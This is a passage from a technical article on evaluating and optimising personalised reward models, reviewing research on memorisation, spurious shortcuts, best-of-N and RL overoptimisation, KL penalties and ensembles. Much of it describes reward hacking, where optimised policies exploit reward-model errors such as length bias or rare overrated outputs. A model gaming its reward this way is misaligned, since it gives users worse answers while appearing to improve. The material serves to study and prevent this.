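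That gap is too small to show that memories made responses worse. Even if all 821 judgements in the study had come from this condition, it would be only about one standard error. The effect of the instructions is more informative:

| Instruction on using memories | Preferred with memories | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
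| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred the version with memories more often than the version without them for GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%) and Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%), but much less often for Gemini 3.1 Pro (31% to 60%). In everyday use, where nobody selects the pairs that differ most, many memories would make little difference.

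Automatic judges chose responses with memories far more often than the participants did. On the pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the response with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge with the participant's memories in its prompt, chose it 67.2% of the time, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 chose it 81.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 predicted participants' choices with 58% accuracy and Skywork-Reward-V2 with 53%, while always picking the response without memories would have given 55%. Giving GPT-5.2 explicit criteria, including when not to use a memory, raised its accuracy only to about 60%.

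Best-of-N with such a judge would tend to select the responses that mention the user's life most, whether or not the user wanted that. Removing the memories from Skywork's prompt reversed its preference for them, but raised its accuracy only to 59%. The reward model that the researchers trained on people's own choices reached 73%. It gave positive weight to memories relevant to the question and to assumptions that the memories justified, and negative weight to assuming more about the person than the question called for.

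## Testing for surface features and dataset artefacts

Skywork-Reward-V2's bias towards memories was easy to spot because only one response in every pair used memories. In an ordinary set of held-out comparisons, the same bias would have shifted the overall accuracy slightly and gone unnoticed, because ranking accuracy doesn't show which property of the responses a reward model relies on.

### High accuracy with the wrong reward

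*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gave an early controlled demonstration with simulated robots. A known formula defined the true reward in each task. The researchers recorded robots that acted with varying amounts of random error, and used the formula to label every possible pair of recordings. 40 recordings gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140, and 324 gave 52,326. They fitted a small neural network to the comparisons and trained a new robot to maximise the network's score.

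These are the results with the largest dataset:

| Task | Ranking accuracy on test pairs | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures, because the failing robots scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones did. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward and −27 on the true reward. The robot trained on the true reward scored 124 on the learned reward and 129 on the true reward.

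The feeding robot's mistake resembles the two-word reply about Hanne's apple tree. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it back also brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the backward movement, so its score kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs made the robot much worse at reaching. When the inputs included the arm's joint angles and speeds, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. Noisy labels also made the robots perform much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. In one experiment, the simulated noisy user mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Leaving out relevant information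 did the most damage. When the reward model had no information about the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

More data helped in some tasks. The success rate for feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but the rate for itch scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In a simpler running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was wrong with 780 comparisons and roughly right with 7,140. All 52,326 comparisons in the largest dataset came from 324 recordings, so it was less varied than its size suggests.

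### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for similar shortcuts in reward models trained on real people's choices between chatbot responses. For each pair, they measured counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = average P(chosen over rejected) with the pair in the training data − the same average with the pair left out

If the model gives the user's choice a probability of 95% when trained on the pair and 93% when trained without it, a general rule is enough to predict the choice. If the second probability is 40%, the model gets the pair right only because that pair was in its training data.

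To estimate both averages, the researchers trained the same model on 25 subsets of the data. Each user's comparisons were in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. Leaving out whole users stopped the model from learning about a held-out choice from the same person's other choices. The data were 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from Community Alignment, a dataset in which people pick the best of four responses by a single language model. The researchers described each response with 84 features, such as its length, emotion and politeness, and added what the datasets recorded about users and conversations. A small network given this information explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

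Their first finding is that the reward models memorised easy pairs. On PRISM, the larger the gap between a user's two ratings, the better the model did on pairs it had trained on, but the gap made little difference on held-out pairs. The training objective for PRISM included the size of this gap, which may explain part of the pattern, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective didn't include it. The researchers argue that an ideal reward model would instead memorise the difficult pairs, which have small gaps. This is doubtful for a personalised model, because people seem to repeat their choices least reliably when the options are nearly tied.

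The models also learned how the datasets were built. On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models consistently scored some language models higher than others, ranking them in nearly the same order as the users did. When a user rejected a response from a popular model, the reward model did much worse on held-out pairs than on trained ones. In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and choices. The evidence for this is weaker, because a group whose choices were merely noisier or unusual would produce the same gap between trained and held-out pairs.

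Which model wrote a response is partly a legitimate signal of quality, because some models write better responses than others. But this signal is useless for best-of-N, where one model writes all N candidates. Accuracy measured on pairs from different models may therefore overstate how well a reward model will choose among those candidates.

Third, the models over-applied simple rules. They relied more on length and complexity for held-out pairs than for training pairs. They could predict choices of longer responses from a general rule but had to memorise choices of shorter ones. In the most heavily memorised group of PRISM pairs, the chosen response was typically very brief, sometimes a single word. The models also predicted choices of compliant responses easily but had to memorise choices of refusals.

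All of this evidence is associational, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't change one property of the data and retrain. Their main reward model had only 1 billion parameters, although a smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. They also trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy on PRISM peaked at 65% after the first and then fell to 63%. A model that stopped earlier would probably memorise less.

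These were global reward models, but a personalised one usually starts from something similar. The answer-first responses Hanne prefers are usually shorter, so a shared model that favours length will often be wrong about her, and her ten clicks have to correct that bias before they can teach the model anything else. In PRISM, the opening turn compares responses from different language models, so a user's apparent taste may also be a liking for one model's style. Learning that preference would not help in a product that uses another model.

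A personal model can also memorise a user's individual comparisons. This study couldn't measure that, because each user was either wholly in the training data or wholly out of it. For a model with a few weights per user, a developer can refit the weights ten times, leaving out a different one of Hanne's comparisons each time. If the model predicts her choices well only when it has trained on them, it has memorised those choices instead of learning her preferences.

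### A benchmark in which stereotypes earn nothing

A language model used as a judge can also rate a response as personalised when the response isn't based on anything about the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen 3.5 27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. The instruction raised the personalisation rating from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10 when the judge also knew nothing about the user, and from 4.9 to 5.5 when the judge could compare the response with a list of the user's attributes.

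APM stands for arbitrary preference mapping. The benchmark describes simulated users by how they write, for example as enthusiastic or anxious, and describes responses by principles such as being persuasive or gentle. In each run, a random matrix C determines which kinds of user like which kinds of response. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run and dislike gentle ones in the next. If a_u lists user u's attributes, their preferences and the reward for a response y are

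p_u = C a_u and r = Σ_j p_uj × J_j(y)

where J_j(y) is the judge's rating of how well the response follows principle j. Each entry of C is positive or negative with equal probability, so its average is zero. A system that ignores the user writes a response that is independent of C, and the expected value of each term is therefore

E[C_ji × a_ui × J_j(y)] = E[C_ji] × E[a_ui × J_j(y)] = 0

The expected reward is zero no matter how biased the judge is. A system can't gain from good general writing or from stereotypes about enthusiastic people, because they count against it in half the runs.

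Each personalisation method learned from feedback from 4,000 simulated users, then generated responses for 1,000 new users after receiving two prompts from each. The table shows each method's ratio of wins to losses against responses without personalisation.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.16 |
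| Style instruction predicted from the user's prompts | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Correct style instruction | 1.64 | 2.88 |

A win-to-loss ratio of 1.79 means winning about 64% of the comparisons that aren't ties. With Qwen, the predicted instruction's ratio rose from 1.52 to 2.21 as the history grew from one prompt to four, and from 1.23 to 1.79 as the number of training users rose from 500 to 4,000. But the method also reduced Qwen's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and by 14.1 points on a test of age stereotypes. Spohn and colleagues call the effects on general ability and fairness generally small, but that description is hard to accept for a 14-point drop.

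APM tests something narrower than whether a system would please Hanne. Its new users supply prompts but no comparisons, and language models wrote their histories. It also gives systems no credit for using real correlations. If anxious writers do tend to like gentle answers, a product should be able to use that. But developers can easily borrow APM's balancing method by adding a simulated user who wants long answers for every one who wants short answers, so that a system that gives everyone the same length gains nothing on average.

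### A test routine

Developers can run five tests on a personalised reward model before using it to choose responses.

| Test | Encouraging result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Predict each user's choices from length alone | The reward model is clearly more accurate | Similar accuracy: it may have learned little except length |
| Score two responses that differ in one feature | The score difference matches the user's own choices on such pairs | A large difference where the user is indifferent: the feature is spurious |
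| Swap in another user's history | Accuracy falls below the global model's, and the user's own history beats it | No change: the model isn't using what is specific to the user |
| Shuffle the training labels and retrain | Accuracy on real choices falls to about 50% | Accuracy stays high: something other than preference reveals the answer |
| Hold out whole topics and source models | The gain over the global model remains | The gain disappears: the model learned the topic or one model's style |

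A rule that predicts choices from response length must also be fitted to each user, because opposite preferences can cancel out. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out choices in Community Alignment. But if half of users chose the longer response 70% of the time and the other half chose the shorter one 70% of the time, a single rule would score 50%, while a rule fitted to each user would score 70%.

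A second baseline should leave out the user's history. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models reach 70–75% without seeing the user's profile, because what individuals ask for overlaps with what most people consider a good answer. A personalised model that scores 75% on this benchmark may therefore have learned nothing about the user.

**One-feature pairs.** *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses "ties", which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature. The reward difference on a tie should be zero, and the average squared difference over many ties measures how much the model relies on the feature. Suppose a developer pads one of Hanne's answers without changing its content or order. If her reward model scores the original 1.39 higher than the padded version, it predicts that she would pick the original 80% of the time.

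The developer of a global model can declare the two versions equally good, but with a personalised model only Hanne can judge, because she might really like short answers. The developer should show her a few such pairs and compare her choices with the model's predictions. Producing the edits in more than one way also helps, since a language model asked to lengthen an answer may make it more formal too.

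**Swapped histories.** On simulated users with strong individual tastes, Eldagla and colleagues found that a user's own fitted weights were about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. The comparison should also include the global model. If accuracy is 65% with the user's own history, 60% with another user's and 65% with the global model, the swap shows only that using the wrong history lowers accuracy.

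**Shuffled labels.** When Eldagla and colleagues reversed each training label with a probability of one half, accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, as expected. The shuffling must come before any other processing. With LoRe's formatting bug, for example, the response labelled as preferred would still appear in plain text, so the model would learn to favour plain text and its accuracy on the real choices would stay near 98%. Shuffling after the formatting step would break the link between plain text and the labels, which would hide the bug. A developer who shuffles only Hanne's labels and keeps the shared part of the model should expect roughly the global model's accuracy, not 50%.

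**New topics and source models.** Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part of their model to PRISM, where it predicted 63.3% of held-out choices and the off-the-shelf reward model predicted 59.0%. On Community Alignment, which was new to the fitted model, the same weights did worse than the off-the-shelf model, at 59.8% against 63.6%. For Hanne, a similar test would be to fit the model to her gardening questions and evaluate it on her cooking questions. At the least, the split between fitting and test data should keep whole conversations together, because pairs from the same turn share responses. Source models matter most when they differ between chosen and rejected responses. In the Pref-LaMP benchmark, for instance, the rejected answers are machine-written, so a reward model can succeed by recognising machine text.

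The length, swapping and shuffling tests need no new data, so it makes sense to run them first. Accuracy for one person is imprecise, so results other than those from one-feature pairs are meaningful only when pooled over many users.

### Removing shortcuts in training

More data of the same kind won't remove a shortcut built into it, so Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data, with a coin toss deciding which response counts as the winner. In the earlier example, where longer answers were always more concrete, the data fixed only the sum of the weights on length and concreteness. Ties that differ only in length push the length weight to zero, which leaves the whole sum for concreteness. Each tie pushes in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the current difference in reward between its two responses. A tie with a difference of 2 therefore pushes almost eight times as hard as one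 with a difference of 0.2, and a tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect. Choosing ties with large differences reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as choosing them at random, but required fewer ties.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes two other methods. RRM adds training examples that contradict an artefact, which weakens the artefact's link to the reward. CROME adds examples in which a relevant attribute has changed, which strengthens that attribute's link to the reward. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), separates the model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't. On mathematics problems, its average reward hardly changed with the length of the answer. Adding sycophantic phrasing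 lowered its accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points on familiar data and 1.1 on unfamiliar data.

Many such methods require someone to name the shortcut in advance, as *DynaCF* (2026) points out. Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and a penalty on length. Responses became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. They recommend checking several biases at once, on responses from an optimised system.

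Another option is to collect better comparisons. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built simple grid worlds with misleading cues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still whenever the agent stops, so a reward model can mistake still water for reaching the goal. Their method picks the most informative examples and ranks them all against each other. In a version with lava to avoid, it raised the average true reward from 8.7 to 17.7. The evidence is modest because each task had only five runs and the simulated preferences had little noise. Two simpler ways of choosing comparisons were often no better than the standard method, which is a reason for caution about asking real users adaptive questions.

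All of these experiments used one reward for everyone, so we don't know how well the remedies work for individual users. Some should carry over. No user wants stray brackets rewarded, so a developer can remove that shortcut from the shared features once for the whole population. But some users do care about length, tone and formatting. Making the reward ignore length would help users who are indifferent to it but fail someone who wants 50-word answers.

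A reasonable design would remove length from the shared features and give each user a separate weight for it. The developer could estimate that weight from pairs of responses that differ only in length, labelled by the user instead of by the coin toss.

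## How optimisation against a reward model fails, and what slows the failure

Giving length its own weight deals with one shortcut, but Hanne's reward model will still contain errors that nobody has noticed. A search over enough responses will find them. The damage depends on how hard the system optimises, which a developer can control.

### The first careful measurement

Researchers knew about overoptimisation long before they could measure it well, because tracking the true reward over a long optimisation run takes a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest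 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the unoptimised policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the rate at which early optimisation raises R, and β is how fast that rate falls.

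The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence of best-of-N depends only on N. Give every possible response a position u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of N draws has density N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winner's position gives

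KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, and for N = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. Generating about 60 times as many responses therefore raises d only from 1.35 to 2.43. The table shows the effect on two invented proxies, both with α = 1.

| N | KL | d | Gold gain, β = 0.25 | Gold gain, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
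| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With the better proxy, 16 responses give 90% of the possible gain. With the weaker proxy, the gain peaks at about six responses, and by 1,000 the result is worse than with no optimisation. For a developer who doesn't know β, a small N is therefore much safer than a large one and loses little of the possible gain.

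Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models did better, mainly because β was smaller. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so policy size made little difference to the risk of overoptimisation.

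KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, though. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A KL limit that is safe for best-of-N therefore can't be used to set a safe limit for reinforcement learning.

### Why the 2,000-comparison threshold does not settle Hanne's case

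Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686. Making four passes instead of one reduced the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially.

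Hanne's ten clicks can't be judged against the figure of 2,000, because the two apply to different tasks. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes a conventional reward model as a language model whose output layer is replaced with a single score and whose parameters are then all adjusted in training. Gao and colleagues' proxies started this way, so they had to learn from comparisons what makes any response better than another. A factorised personal model learns that from other people's data. It is as accurate as the shared model before Hanne clicks anything, and her clicks only have to adjust a few weights.

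The threshold applies to the shared model, and to separate reward models trained for each user from an ordinary language model. A personal model with eight weights can learn something from far fewer comparisons, but that doesn't make it safe to optimise against. Its α and β could be quite different from those of a global proxy, and ranking accuracy alone won't reveal them.

### Selection on noise

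Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is simple statistics. Let the proxy score be X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain from choosing a response with a high proxy score is

true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The slope of the line that best predicts the true reward X from the proxy reward X + Z, where Z is the error, gives the fraction of any proxy gain that is real. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, this fraction is a quarter.

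For a factorised model, this fraction depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose there are eight independent features, each with a variance of 1 across the candidate responses, and that Hanne's true reward has a variance of 4. Suppose also that each fitted weight has an error variance of 4/n after n comparisons, as in the earlier shrinkage example. The errors in the eight weights then add 32/n to the variance of the score, and the real share of the gain is

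4 / (4 + 32/n) = n / (n + 8)

That is 56% with ten comparisons, 86% with 50 and 93% with 100. The 56% figure is optimistic because the 4/n approximation is poor with so little data.

With noise of this kind, the expected true reward is the same fraction of the proxy score at every score. It therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls as the proxy score rises. If the true reward and the error both have a variance of 1, best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 2.50 on average and the true reward by 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29.

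Some other kind of error must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike any in the training data, on which the proxy's rules stop working. The two-word reply about Hanne's apple tree was one such response. The explanation fits their finding that β shrinks as proxies get larger, but they inferred the cause from the shape of the curves and didn't test it directly.

### Which errors turn the curve down

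Independent errors can make the true reward fall if extreme values are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the true reward back to where it started. This happens because nearly every output selected at that point scores highly because of a very large error.

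A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a policy wants to raise its average score by 10 by occasionally producing a response with a huge error. If it produces that response with probability a, and the original policy did so with probability q, the KL divergence is about a × log(a/q). The cost depends on the tail:

| Score of the rare response | How often the policy must produce it | KL cost if the chance of a score above t is 1/t² | KL cost if the chance is e^(−t) |
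|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.012 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00016 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, a given gain takes less optimisation as the error exploited becomes more extreme, whereas with the lighter tail the amount needed stays at about 10.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models from 2023. Scores for ordinary text were close to normally distributed. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences, and using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence while raising the reward by about 0.02. A developer can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward. In LoRe, where a user's weights add up to one, capping every feature also caps the total reward.

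Reward model errors that are independent of quality also can't make the average result worse than no optimisation, because a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, heavily optimised summaries were worse than the originals, so independent errors can't be the whole explanation. The reward model must have overrated bad summaries in particular.

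The effect of optimising against a proxy reward depends as much on which responses the proxy overrates as on how much it overrates them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small example with exact answers, using two proxies with the same largest error, 0.9. With the first proxy, the overrated outputs are rare and poor, and best-of-N raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before the reward falls towards 0.10. With the second, the largest error is on an output the policy already produces often, and the true reward declines from the start.

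Raising N makes a rare reward-model error more likely to appear among the candidates. If 1% of the policy's replies to Hanne are two-word replies that her reward model overrates, at least one appears among 16 candidates 15% of the time and among 1,000 candidates almost always. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a worst-case bound for this effect. If the reward model's typical error is ε, in some cases best-of-N loses at least a constant times √N × ε, up to a ceiling. With an error of 0.1, N = 100 is enough to reach that ceiling.

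Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as N grows, the true reward follows one of four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If this always held and the true reward rose at first, a developer could increase N until the true reward began to fall, then stop.

The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the proxy ranking and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.41 for a single response, 0.11 for best-of-10, 0.68 for best-of-200 and 0.01 for best-of-5,000, so it changes direction more than once as N grows. The average is guaranteed to change direction at most once only if the true reward does the same along the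 proxy ranking. That condition is often plausible, but it makes sense to test several values of N instead of stopping at the first drop.

Khalaf and colleagues also provide HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best value of N using responses that have both a proxy score and a true reward. For a personalised system, the true reward has to come from users' own judgements. One user can't supply enough of them, so a developer would have to choose N for groups of users with similar amounts of data.

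### Direct preference methods overoptimise too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit TLDR comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

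Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With weak penalties, the model was often at its best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula. The smallest models got worse almost immediately, while the largest hardly got worse under IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve, but win rates still fell.

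This happens because comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. DPO has an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), where π is the trained policy and π₀ the original one. The loss depends only on the difference in this reward between the two responses in a pair. It doesn't fix the pair's total probability, so training can make both responses less likely and make a response that nobody has judged more likely.

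Suppose Hanne sees the same pair of responses twice and picks a different one each time. The loss is lowest when the policy treats the two as equally good. It can do this by giving each of them half the time, or by giving each almost never and a third, unseen response nearly always. Rafailov and colleagues observed this kind of drift towards unseen responses in a small simulated task with a single comparison.

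They also found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy had almost no relationship to the quality of the policy's summaries. Developers who fine-tune on an individual's comparisons, as in one arm of *PRISM-X*, therefore can't use held-out ranking accuracy to decide when to stop training, and need to judge responses from several points in training instead.

### How far the data can support optimisation

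Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true reward can rise by at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit. More comparisons are wasted on a system that barely optimises, and more optimisation is wasted on a reward model with little data.

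They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. It also fitted well when about a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape. The smooth fit also makes a jump near 2,000 comparisons unlikely, and Gao and colleagues' threshold may be partly a product of their older models.

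The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with log M. Best-of-N uses a KL of about log N − 1, so N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. If 4 responses suit users with 10 comparisons, about 20 might suit users with 50. This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, and because a personal model also draws on other users' comparisons. But it suggests that giving every user the same N is a mistake.

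The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. In the proofs, the proxy score is the average true reward given the data, so it is never too high on average, and choosing the top score carries no penalty. Real proxies lack this property. Shrinking a user's weights towards the population average brings a personal model closer to having it, if the assumed spread of tastes is about right.

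The severity of the reversal varies across other experiments. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a different family of models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, saw the gold score collapse when they optimised a small policy against an ordinary reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the gold score levelled off instead, but between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward, so a developer watching only the proxy would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

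### KL penalties, early stopping and retraining

A KL penalty is the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments a stronger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, which had the same effect as stopping training early. At any penalty strength, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

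Both methods require knowing where to stop. The reward model's score can't show this, because it keeps rising throughout optimisation. Finding the stopping point takes an independent measure of quality, and the cost of that measure is the main practical limit on early stopping.

One penalty strength also won't suit every user, because more consistent choices produce larger fitted rewards. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward and β is the penalty strength. Doubling a user's rewards therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty, even if the user's ten clicks were consistent only by coincidence. Setting a KL target for each user avoids this problem. Best-of-N sampling avoids it automatically, because it uses only the order of the scores.

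Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's responses and retrain the reward model. This directly addresses responses outside the old training data. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, if α and β stay constant. Splitting doesn't reduce the loss from noise. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust choice. Each round uses up more of Hanne's patience, so the new comparisons should focus on responses that score unusually high.

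### Ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should score lower on the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

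Suppose the five models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.5. But its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 0. The second response ranks higher under both cautious rules because the models agree on it, so its score stays at 1.5.

When a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-N by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation even at N = 12,500, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, which considerably reduced the gain.

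*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) later found that ensembles don't prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because all the models in an ensemble make the same errors. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models is expensive.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for lighter estimates of uncertainty because even fine-tuned ensembles need extra memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts three output heads on one shared model and gets gold scores close to those of a full ensemble. Fu and Xue train several expert sub-networks and merge them into one ordinary reward model. Its gold score during reinforcement learning was generally higher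 than that of four-model ensembles, though it still declined after its peak. Their gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so the test would not detect any error that comes from that data.

Building an ensemble of personal weights on frozen features takes little computation, because each model has only eight weights to refit. Changing the random seed doesn't produce different models, because the fitting problem is convex and, with the usual penalty on large weights, has only one solution. The developer has to vary the data instead, for example by refitting on random resamples of Hanne's ten comparisons. The resulting models still share the same features and draw on the same ten comparisons. If Hanne chose the shorter response every time, all of them would predict that she prefers shorter responses.

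### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar responses without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses from the policy. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward. Best-of-N then chooses the response with the highest adjusted reward.

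They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model on reasoning problems with known answers. The small network was trained only on responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

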